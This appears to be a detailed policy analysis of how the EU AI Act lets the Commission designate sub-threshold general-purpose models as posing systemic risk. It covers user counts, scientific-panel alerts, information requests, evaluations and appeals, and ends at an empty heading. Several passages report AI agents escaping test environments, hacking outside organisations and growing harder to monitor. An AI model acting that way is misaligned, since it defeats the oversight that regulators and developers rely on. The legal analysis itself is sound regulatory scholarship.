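Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, and runs no service of its own. Forty hosting companies offer the model, each with 500 business customers in the EU. The developer has no registered users, while the hosts have 20,000 business accounts between them. If criterion (f) covers only businesses registered with the developer, the presumption can never apply to this model. If it covers businesses registered with any host, the presumption probably applies, though some businesses may have accounts with several hosts. If every business had accounts with three, there would be fewer than 6,700 separate businesses, below the 10,000 needed for the presumption.

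The second reading fits the text better, because criterion (f) does not specify who must make the model available. But the total would still be incomplete, because the study's method would miss hosts below the reporting threshold and deliberately excludes individuals who run a model for their own use. Modified copies also complicate the count. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Users of a lightly modified copy should therefore count towards the original, even if the host offers the copy under another name.

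When a model is offered through an API, the number of business customers may not reflect how widely it is used. Suppose a photo-sharing app with 20 million EU users sends all its requests to one model through a single account. The model's provider has one business customer, so the presumption in (f) does not apply. The presumption would apply if 10,000 small firms each opened an account to try the model and then forgot about it, even though hardly anyone used the model.

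Under the study's method, the app company would report 20 million users and the model's provider would report one. Criterion (g) could correct this if the app's users count as end-users of the model. The third draft of the EU's code of practice, which Röttger and colleagues quote, counted people who use a system that contains the model. The draft has no legal force, but its approach is sensible.

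The third case is a chatbot that switches between models without telling its users. Suppose it has 30 million users who each send 20 requests a month. The software sends the four hardest to a large model and the other 16 to a small one. If a person counts as a model's user only when it handles more than five of their requests a month, the small model has 30 million users and the large one has none. If more than three requests are enough, both have 30 million. The company's records contain the information needed to count users, but the result depends entirely on the minimum chosen.

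The company could also replace one model with another overnight. The new model would start with the old one's 30 million users, but the old model's designation would not carry over to it. The Commission's approach to versions limits this problem. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission treats all versions that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so only a model from a new run would need a new designation. The study counts exact versions separately, so the authority would have to add up the figures for each model's versions without counting the same people twice.

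Public user figures rarely solve these problems because they describe services rather than models. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Its search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's news report *Commission*. That is more than three times the law's threshold of 45 million, but the figure does not show how many people used any particular model.

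### Whether the Commission can demand the figures

The study does not address whether the Act allows the reporting it proposes. Article 91 lets the European Commission request a provider's required documentation and any other information necessary for "assessing compliance". Having many users is not a breach, so a provider below the compute threshold could object that its user numbers are irrelevant to compliance. Article 91(3) offers a firmer basis because it lets the Commission require information that the scientific panel needs for its tasks, if the panel makes a substantiated request.

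Both powers apply only to the provider of the model. In the open-weight example, the provider does not have the figures, and the hosts that have them are not providers. The photo-sharing company is not a provider either. The Commission could ask these companies to cooperate, but Article 91 would not let it compel them.

Monthly reporting is even harder to fit into the Act. Article 91 provides for individual requests, which must each state their legal basis and purpose, but not for a permanent duty on hundreds of companies. A delegated act under Article 52(4), in the European Commission's text, could define "registered business user" or add a figure to criterion (g). Requiring hosts to report would go beyond specifying the criteria, so the full scheme would probably need new legislation.

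The Commission also receives information about very large services under the Digital Services Act. But under recital 32 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, officials may use information obtained under either that law or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This restriction presumably doesn't affect published user totals, but it likely covers confidential records of which model answered which users, which would be much more useful.

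### Burdens, priorities and staff

Röttger and colleagues list several objections to using reach but do not decide whether they outweigh the benefits. A criterion based only on reach would include weaker but popular models, whose providers would have to pay for compliance. It could also draw attention away from frontier capabilities, which some people consider the most serious source of risk. Political bias and discrimination are contentious, and some governments do not consider them technical safety issues. The authority would need experts in social harms as well as in cyberattacks and weapons, which could strain its resources.

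The objection about burdens is weaker if the second threshold is in the millions, because few models would reach it. But hundreds of companies would still have to file monthly reports. Staffing is the more serious constraint, even though the AI Office is growing. In summer 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act Explorer* carried a notice of 40 new posts at the Office for enforcing the Act. The same staff would also have to supervise the most advanced models, and a thorough study of how a chatbot influences its users could occupy several of them for months.

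### Whether the extra duties would reduce the harm

Designation is worthwhile only if the duties in Article 55 would help, and their value varies greatly for harms that come from a model's reach. Protecting a model against theft does not reduce its political bias. Reporting serious incidents helps little when the harm is a slow change in opinion with no clear date. Adversarial testing could reveal bias, but testers usually use it to look for dangerous abilities.

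The most useful duty that comes with designation is the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider could test its model's answers on political topics, compare how it treats different groups, and retrain it to correct any problems. Röttger and colleagues checked whether the third draft of the code of practice would encourage this. The draft singled out four risks, all from frontier capabilities, and listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes among further risks that providers might consider. They concluded that most of the draft's commitments were general enough to cover risks from reach, and that a provider's report on its model could include tests for bias. However, a provider could also have followed the draft without much difficulty while doing little about bias.

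The Digital Services Act already requires the largest services to do some of this work. Companies must assess and mitigate the risks of the service as a whole, including the effects of its design, which a model's provider may not control. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms and search engines, under the European Commission's *Article 75*. Recital 32 of the Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing those systems. Designating the model as well would add less if it powers a chatbot of ChatGPT's size than if many smaller services share it.

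If 30 apps, each with three million EU users, relied on the same model, none would come near the 45 million threshold, yet together they could expose up to 90 million people to the same bias. Correcting the model once would be far more efficient than asking 30 companies to work around the bias. But the Commission would first have to find out that all 30 apps used the model, and the Act gives it no clear power to require the companies to disclose this.

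## Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission has to know about a model to designate it, but in its view, providers of models below the compute threshold have no duty to notify it. The Act therefore relies partly on qualified alerts from the scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts.

### Two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90(1), which the European Commission's *Article 90* page reproduces, the panel may issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model:

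- (a) "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or
- (b) "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51".

An alert under point (a) is a risk alert, and an alert under point (b) is a classification alert.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel does not have to prove that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones; the Commission has to do that if it later designates the model. The Act does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". Evidence that people were using a model to break into hospital networks in several member states would probably be enough, but a general worry about powerful AI presumably would not.

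Point (a) also refers to "risk" rather than "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On that wording, the panel could send an alert about a weak but popular model, although the article's title refers to systemic risks. Under either point, the model must be general-purpose, so an alert about a protein-design model such as ESM3 would raise the same dispute over generality as a designation would.

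Article 90(3) sets out what an alert must contain:

- the provider's point of contact
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative

The panel therefore does not have to supply benchmark scores, a compute estimate or an analysis of the Annex XIII criteria, although an alert without any of these would give the AI Office little to work with. The first item refers to the provider of the model "with systemic risk concerned", as if the model were already in the category. Since an alert can be about a model that nobody has yet classified, the phrase must mean the model that the alert is about.

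### The mismatch with Article 52(4)

Under Article 52(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may designate a model ex officio or after a qualified alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", which covers only risk alerts. This is odd, because a classification alert is a warning that a model may belong in the category that designation puts it in. Article 51(1)(b), which creates the power to designate, refers to a qualified alert without limiting the grounds for it.

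Read literally, Article 52(4) allows a risk alert to lead to designation, but a classification alert can only prompt an investigation. This reading is more defensible than it first appears, because a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(b) only "based on a decision of the Commission". A model that has not been designated can therefore meet only the other Article 51 condition, high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a).

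Classification alerts would cover models that match the best on the market but whose providers have not notified the Commission. The Commission can designate those models under Article 52(1), which does not mention alerts. Risk alerts would cover models that fall under Article 52(4), whose capabilities or impact are only equivalent to those of the best models.

The recitals mostly count against the literal reading. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, the panel should be able to send an alert when it suspects that a model meets "the criteria that would lead to a classification". "Would lead" suggests that the classification has not yet been decided, and "criteria" is the Act's word for the factors in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that "should possibly be classified" as posing systemic risk. But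 the sentence before it concerns models that already meet the requirements, though the Commission did not know or had not been told, so Recital 113 also fits the literal reading.

The other explanation is that Article 52(4) contains a drafting error and was meant to refer to point (b) of Article 90(1) or to the whole paragraph. The Act contains a similar mistake in Article 91(3), which, in the European Commission's text, refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)". Article 68(2) sets out the experts' qualifications. Their tasks are in Article 68(3), which the Commission cites in its own rules for the panel. The Digital Omnibus corrected neither reference, so its failure to amend Article 52(4) is only weak evidence that the legislators intended the current wording.

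The February 2024 draft of the provision, then numbered *Article 68h*, already listed concrete identifiable risk first, so the mismatch does not seem to come from a late change in the order of the two grounds.

Commentators tend to ignore the distinction. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists both grounds and then describes designation as a possible result of an alert, without distinguishing between them. The cross-reference is probably an error, because Article 51(1)(b) allows a designation to follow any qualified alert. But a court would have to depart from the express cross-reference to allow designation on either ground, and it might prefer a literal reading that still gives every provision an effect.

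Whether a classification alert can itself trigger a designation matters little as long as the Commission can act on its own initiative (ex officio). If the panel sends such an alert about a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission can study the alert, gather its own evidence and designate the model ex officio. Article 52(4) does not restrict what prompts such a designation.

The mismatch could still matter in court if the Commission named a classification alert as its only basis for designating a model, because the provider could argue that Article 52(4) does not allow this. The Commission can avoid that argument by stating that it is acting ex officio, and the panel can help by citing both grounds whenever the evidence supports them.

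The panel would find it hardest to cite both grounds for a model whose only notable feature is its number of users. Having fifty million users is not in itself a concrete identifiable risk, so the panel could not send a risk alert without some evidence of harm. On the literal reading, it could not send a classification alert either, because the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have to start the designation process itself.

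### How the panel issues an alert

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which it adopted on 7 March 2025. An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members of the panel may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative. They do not need the AI Office's permission.
2. They collect the evidence and write the alert, with at least the contents that Article 90(3) requires. The regulation does not prescribe a form or a minimum amount of evidence.
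3. The panel votes. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which the AI Office must provide. The panel can later use the interface to correct, change or withdraw the alert.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert.
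6. If it goes ahead, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat, in consultation with the Chair, then appoints a rapporteur (a lead expert) and two contributors to advise the Commission.

An alert needs the support of a majority of all panel members, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against. If 40 members took part and 30 supported the alert, it would fail. The panel's rules of procedure can reduce this effect, because the regulation requires them to cover voting by "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. The panel may also add more specific steps for alerts, but it needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

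Under the regulation, experts are paid for work as a rapporteur or contributor only when the AI Office has requested the task, so members have little financial reason to start an alert. A member who spends several weeks testing a small model and drafting an alert about it would apparently not be paid.

The AI Office can also extend the two-week deadline by requesting more information. It may do so at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. If the panel sent an alert on 1 February 2027, the AI Office would normally have to decide by 15 February. If it asked a question on 10 February and received the answer on 1 March, it would have until 15 March. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask.

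Some flexibility is reasonable because the AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. Two weeks is enough to judge whether an alert deserves an investigation, but hardly enough to test a model thoroughly.

Under the regulation, the AI Office must decide within those two weeks whether to take measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which contain the investigative and corrective powers. Designation falls under Article 52, so the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether to designate a model after an alert.

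The AI Office also does not have to explain why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses to request information for the panel. A panel member who disagreed with the closure could prepare a new alert with better evidence, but would have to guess what was wrong with the first one.

Members may not disclose confidential information they acquire through their work on the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who do. A member whose alert failed could probably still criticise the model in public, but only with information obtained elsewhere.

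The panel can influence a designation without an alert. Its tasks under *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy) include advising the AI Office on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. The implementing regulation does not require a majority of the panel for such advice, and the Commission could rely on the advice when designating a model ex officio. An alert needs more support from panel members, but it obliges the AI Office to respond by a deadline, which ordinary advice does not.

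### Obtaining information from a provider

Panel members preparing an alert may lack the facts they need, such as a model's training compute or number of users. The panel cannot demand this information from a provider, but it can ask the Commission to request it under Article 91(3), following the procedure in the implementing regulation.

The request must come from a rapporteur appointed for one of the panel's tasks, and at least a third of the members must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing its task and that the request is limited to what the task requires. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete request to assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which issues the request to the provider.

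A full panel of 60 would need the following support for each step:

| Step | Members needed | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing with stakeholders | 3 to request it | The Chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Request for information from a provider | 20 to authorise it | The AI Office and then the Commission |
| Qualified alert | 31 to approve it | The AI Office |

A hearing is the easiest way to gather evidence, but the list of participants and the conclusions are public, so the panel might prefer not to hold one if it suspected a provider of hiding what its model could do.

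Information requests are harder to use for alerts that members start themselves, because a request requires a rapporteur and starting an alert does not make a member one. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the Chair, so the members would need the Commission first to appoint one of them and then to send the request.

Restricted access to information is another difficulty. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the information the provider supplies, and only for a limited time. Before they receive it, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it secure. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees risks to confidentiality.

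Suppose the documents show that a model below the compute threshold matches the best models in an unpublished test of hacking ability. At most three people would have read the results, but 31 would have to vote for an alert based on them. The other members would have to rely on the rapporteur's account, and the regulation does not specify how much of the documents the rapporteur may disclose. Members could more easily share published evidence or the results of their own tests with the whole panel. This makes alerts about open-weight models easier to support, because members can examine those models without the provider's help.

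### The panel's members and their independence

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the maximum under the implementing regulation. They serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms.

The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Most members work in academia, and the rest for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Their expertise includes capability evaluation, cyberattacks and compute measurement, which are all directly relevant to the Annex XIII criteria.

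Several panel members have already worked on how to classify models. Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the proposal to combine benchmark scores into one number, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi co-wrote the framework for measuring generality. Yoshua Bengio supported a revision of the compute threshold. The panel should therefore be well qualified to judge whether a low-compute model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

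No country may have more than three members on the panel, and at least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of the associated countries in the European Economic Area. On the published list, 49 of the 60 members are such nationals, one more than the minimum. The other 11 come from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and China.

Under the implementing regulation, panel members may not be employed by, or have a contract with, an AI provider during their term if this could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and update the declaration when circumstances change. The declarations are public. Article 68 also forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone when carrying out the panel's tasks.

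These rules protect the panel from companies better than they protect it from the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and decides who works on which task. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the secretariat. Members can prepare an alert and vote on it without the Commission's approval, so these arrangements don't give the Commission a veto. But the panel depends on the Commission for its staff and for any confidential evidence, even though it may need to push the Commission into acting.

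### What the panel has done so far

The Commission had expected the panel to be useful much earlier. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission believed that the AI Office could act on these alerts from August 2025, despite having few formal tools.

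At that point there was no panel to send alerts. Applications were open until 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the members only ten months into the year that the alerts were supposed to cover. The legal basis for an alert in the remaining two months was doubtful, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the alert procedure.

Since the summer, the panel has focused mainly on the most advanced models. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI. Members later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

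In mid-November, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës met the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, to discuss how the Forum and the scientific panel could work together. Leaders of both bodies had a similar discussion with the AI Board, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, in Brussels on 23 November. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and where it wanted scientific advice. Members, who had been appointed almost six months earlier, then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

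By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the panel had announced a qualified alert. The panel could still have sent one. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the implementing regulation does not mention publishing alerts, so the AI Office could receive an alert and close it without the public finding out.

The AI Office has also invited members to suggest topics for the panel's future work. Models below the compute threshold would be an obvious topic, since their providers are the least likely to come forward. A member who found a dangerous model below the threshold could propose an alert without the AI Office agreeing to the topic, but would still need 30 colleagues to support it.

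## Designation on the Commission's own initiative

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, without waiting for the scientific panel. Article 52(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, does not set out a procedure for this. It requires no formal opening step or minimum amount of evidence, and sets no deadline. Most of the procedural rules therefore come from the Commission's general powers over providers and from EU administrative law.

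As a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 58 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. It sells the model as a coding agent to 400 carefully chosen firms in the EU and publishes few test results. In March 2027, the AI Office hears that the agent is as good as the market leaders at finding security flaws in software.

### Two powers to designate

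The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(1) as well as Article 52(4), but its 2025 guidelines treat the Article 52(1) power as a remedy for a provider's failure to notify. On that reading, the Commission would use Article 52(4) for the coding company's model, because the model is below the compute threshold and the company has nothing to notify.

That would change if the company had also spent 4 × 10^24 FLOP on generating synthetic training data and left this out of its compute figure. Such compute counts towards the total, so the true figure would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company should have notified the Commission within two weeks. The Commission could then designate the model under Article 52(1) and fine the company.

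Article 52(1) is worded more broadly than the guidelines suggest. It requires only that the Commission received no notification, whether or not the provider had to send one. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 113 Subsequent classificaton of AI models with systemic risk*, an unofficial copy, distinguishes models that had "not been known" from those whose provider "has failed to notify". On that reading, the Commission could use Article 52(1) for any low-compute model that matched the best models on the market.

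The choice of legal basis affects the provider's rights. Under Article 52(5), a provider can request reassessment only if its model was designated under Article 52(4). Under Article 52(2), a provider submits its arguments against classification with its notification, so a provider that never notified has had no chance to make them. If there has been no breach, Article 52(4) is the fairer basis for designation and easier to defend in court.

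### How the Commission might learn of a model

Recital 113 refers to the AI Office's own monitoring as well as alerts from the panel. Much of what the AI Office hears will come from other people, though. It now has three reporting channels, which Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes for the Chinese business outlet Yicai:

- Any person or organisation can use a complaint tool to report a suspected breach of rules that the AI Office alone enforces.
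- Downstream providers, which build someone else's model into their own products, can report failures to meet the duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity.
- People who work with AI providers can report suspected breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

These channels are for reporting breaches, but a provider below the compute threshold may not have broken any rule. Someone who thinks its model is dangerous has no obvious form for reporting that concern. The Commission could still act on the concern if it arrived through one of the breach channels.

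In the invented case, a software firm that builds the agent into its own product complains that the documentation barely covers the agent's skill at finding flaws. A former employee then uses the whistleblower tool to describe internal tests in which the agent matched the market leaders. The employee's report is more valuable because outsiders cannot see a company's unpublished results or how much compute it used. Public benchmarks help little because few testers have access to the agent, though they would be much more useful for an open-weight model.

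The AI Office can easily miss incidents even at the most closely watched companies, and a little-known company with 400 customers would be much easier to overlook. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

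### Asking the provider for information

The AI Office would probably begin with a structured dialogue with the provider, which Article 91 allows before the Commission sends a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answers.

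The documentation the Act requires from most providers covers much of criteria (a) to (d) in Annex XIII. The Act requires safety test results only in the documentation of systemic-risk models.

Under Article 91, the Commission can obtain those results only if it shows that it needs them to assess compliance. Its best argument is that a model with high-impact capabilities enters the category automatically, so its provider already has the extra duties in Article 55. The Commission cannot tell whether the coding company is complying with Article 55 without knowing how capable its agent is. This argument does not work for a model that is widely used but lacks high-impact capabilities.

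The AI Office contacts the coding company in April 2027, and the Commission follows with a formal request. The company confirms the figure of 7 × 10^24 FLOP and sends its documentation. It refuses to hand over its security tests, arguing that it had no duty to carry them out.

The Commission would also want to check the compute figure. Estimates based on parameters and tokens, or on chips and training time, would not include compute the company had used earlier to generate synthetic data. In November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) warned more broadly, in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

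### The requests of 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU.

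Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which implies that the AI Office also wrote to providers of ordinary general-purpose models. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. General requests like these could therefore help it find models to designate, particularly if it asked each provider how its model compares with the leading ones.

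Later requests concerned incidents where developers lost control of AI agents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

The Commission later asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The wording of Article 91 most clearly allows questions like these, about how leading developers manage risks they already have a duty to manage. A request to find out whether a smaller model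 belongs in the systemic-risk category would be easier to dispute.

### Whether the Commission may test a model before classifying it

If the documents are not enough, the Commission will want to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two purposes for which the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model, after consulting the AI Board:

- (a) to assess whether the provider is complying with its obligations, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
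- (b) to investigate EU-level systemic risks of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in particular after a risk alert from the scientific panel

The wording of point (b) is circular, although it seems the natural basis for testing a model suspected of posing systemic risk. The Commission may run the tests only if the model is already in the systemic-risk category, but it needs the results to decide whether the model belongs in that category.

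The Act may use the phrase loosely, as Article 90(3) does when describing the subject of an alert. Point (b) also mentions risk alerts. If the AI Office could evaluate only classified models, it could not use point (b) to test an unclassified model that the panel had warned about.

The provider has a good argument in reply that the words "with systemic risk" should narrow point (b) of Article 92(1), because only that point adds them, while the article's opening words refer to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A court also has reason not to read the wording broadly against a provider, since a provider that refuses access risks a fine.

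The Commission could instead argue that a model with high-impact capabilities is in the category by law, even before anyone has confirmed that it has them. Point (b) would then cover a model that the Commission had good reason to believe was one of the most advanced. But if the tests showed that the model lacked those capabilities, the provider could argue that the Commission never had the power to run them.

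Point (a) is a safer basis because it applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission still has to identify an obligation that the coding company may have breached, and there are three candidates.

The duty to notify is the least promising basis for ordering tests. The Commission does not expect this company to notify, so it could hardly order tests to find out whether the company should have notified.

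Documentation is a better basis. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider must help downstream companies understand its model's capabilities and limitations. Tests could show whether the coding company's description of its agent is accurate, but they would have to be relevant to that question. If the Commission used the documentation only as a pretext, the company could accuse it of misusing its powers, which is one of the grounds on which the EU courts can annul a decision. The Commission also cannot use this basis for open-source models that are exempt from the documentation duties.

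Article 55 is the best basis for testing the agent. If the agent matches the most advanced models, the company should already be assessing and reducing the systemic risks it poses. The Commission can test the agent to find out whether those duties apply and whether the company is meeting them. The company's refusal to supply its security tests would help show that the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient.

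Even this argument does not cover a model that can enter the category only by designation under Article 52(4), such as one that is comparable to the best models but does not match them. Its provider has no duties under Article 55 until the Commission designates it, so before then there is no compliance to assess.

Voluntary cooperation provides some of the missing information. Article 92(7) allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model. A provider that believes its model is unremarkable has a reason to cooperate, since good evidence could end the inquiry. That reason is much weaker if the provider knows its model is exceptional, and refusing a dialogue is not one of the grounds for a fine.

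The Commission can also test a model without special powers if it can download the model or buy access to it. The gap therefore matters most for closed models offered only to selected customers, and for tests that require more access than customers get. The legislators could close this gap by extending point (b) to models that the Commission is considering for designation. The Commission could not do this by delegated act, because its power to adopt such acts does not cover Article 92.

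### What an evaluation would involve

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* contains the detailed rules on evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The Commission requests access by a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. If necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, the Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs of what the testers do, which would make it harder for the provider to train its model for the same tests later.

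Access to the weights would be particularly useful in the invented case, because the agent refuses requests to attack other people's systems. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that testers must decide how to interpret a refusal. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible but stresses that it is a choice about which error to prefer.

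OpenAI's choice is cautious when a developer is checking its own model. It would be a poor basis for designation, because the Commission has to prove its case and some models refuse tasks they could not do anyway. Testers with access to the weights could train the model not to refuse and then measure what it can do.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, which would help the AI Office's small evaluation unit. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. It must take into account any contracts the experts had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. The coding company could object to an expert it thought lacked independence or expertise.

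The AI Office is still learning how to run longer inspections. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with employee-like access over an extended period. The workshop will cover how much access evaluators need, how long they should stay and what they may publish. Because the workshop concerns models with systemic risk, it may not address how to test a model whose classification is in doubt.

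In the hypothetical case, testers find in the summer of 2027 that the agent detects about as many software flaws as the market leaders but has much less general knowledge. The Commission concludes that the agent's capabilities are equivalent to high-impact capabilities and prepares a designation under Article 52(4).

The company can keep selling the agent in the meantime. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there appears to have been an infringement, not if the Commission just suspects that a model should be designated.

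### The right to be heard and the duty to give reasons

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people and companies to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual decision that would harm them. A provider therefore has the right to be heard before designation, although Article 52 does not mention a hearing. The provider may also see its file, subject to confidentiality, and the Commission must give reasons for its decision.

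The Commission's guidelines describe this process for cases where the Commission rejects a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. The provider receives a draft of the decision in advance, can consult its file, and is told the reasons for the final decision. The guidelines do not repeat these steps for designation, but the Charter applies there too. A company facing designation arguably has a greater need to be heard, since it may not have submitted any arguments before.

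The implementing regulation has much more detailed rules, but they apply to fines. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to comment on the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents if they agree not to pass them on.

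A general clause may help with designation, because it requires the Commission to take account of people's ability to exercise their right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act. The Commission could also voluntarily follow the rules on fines, though 21 days would be short for a company that wanted to repeat the tests.

Access to the file could cause a dispute because designation requires a comparison. If the Commission compared the agent with unpublished results from competitors, the coding company would need those results to challenge the comparison, while the competitors would want to keep them secret. The Commission could let only outside experts see them. It would be simpler to run the same tests on leading models that anyone can buy access to and disclose the results.

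The Commission sends the company a draft decision in September 2027 and gives it four weeks to reply. The company argues that an agent with so little general knowledge cannot be equivalent to the best models, and that 400 vetted customers cannot create a systemic risk. The Commission has to answer both arguments. Its decision has to explain why the agent's skill at finding flaws outweighs its weaknesses, not just list a value for each of the seven criteria, and the explanation has to be clear enough for a court to review the judgement.

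### The decision, the list and reassessment

The Commission adopts its decision on 2 November 2027 and informs the company on 4 November, when the duties in Article 55 begin. Article 52 provides no transition period, so the draft decision is also a practical warning to start preparing.

The company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation. It has about two months to bring the case, and the designation remains in force during the proceedings unless the court suspends it.

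Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to add the agent to its public list of systemic-risk models, but the Act does not require it to publish the decision or its reasons. The list also does not have to distinguish between designated models and those that qualified automatically. If the Commission published only the agent's name, other providers would learn little about how the Commission applies the criteria. A version of the decision without confidential details would be much more useful to them.

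The company can request a reassessment from 2 May 2028, six months after the decision. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs such requests to EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting documents. The request must be based on reasons that have arisen since the designation, such as a large improvement in other companies' models.

A mistake in the original tests would not be grounds for reassessment, because it did not arise after the designation. The company has to raise it in court, and the deadline for doing so passes months before the company can request a reassessment. It therefore has to decide whether to sue without knowing whether the Commission would later withdraw the designation.

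The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and decides on 1 September 2028 to maintain the designation, the company can ask again from 1 March 2029. The Act sets no deadline for answering a request and does not suspend the extra duties while the company waits.

### The record of designations

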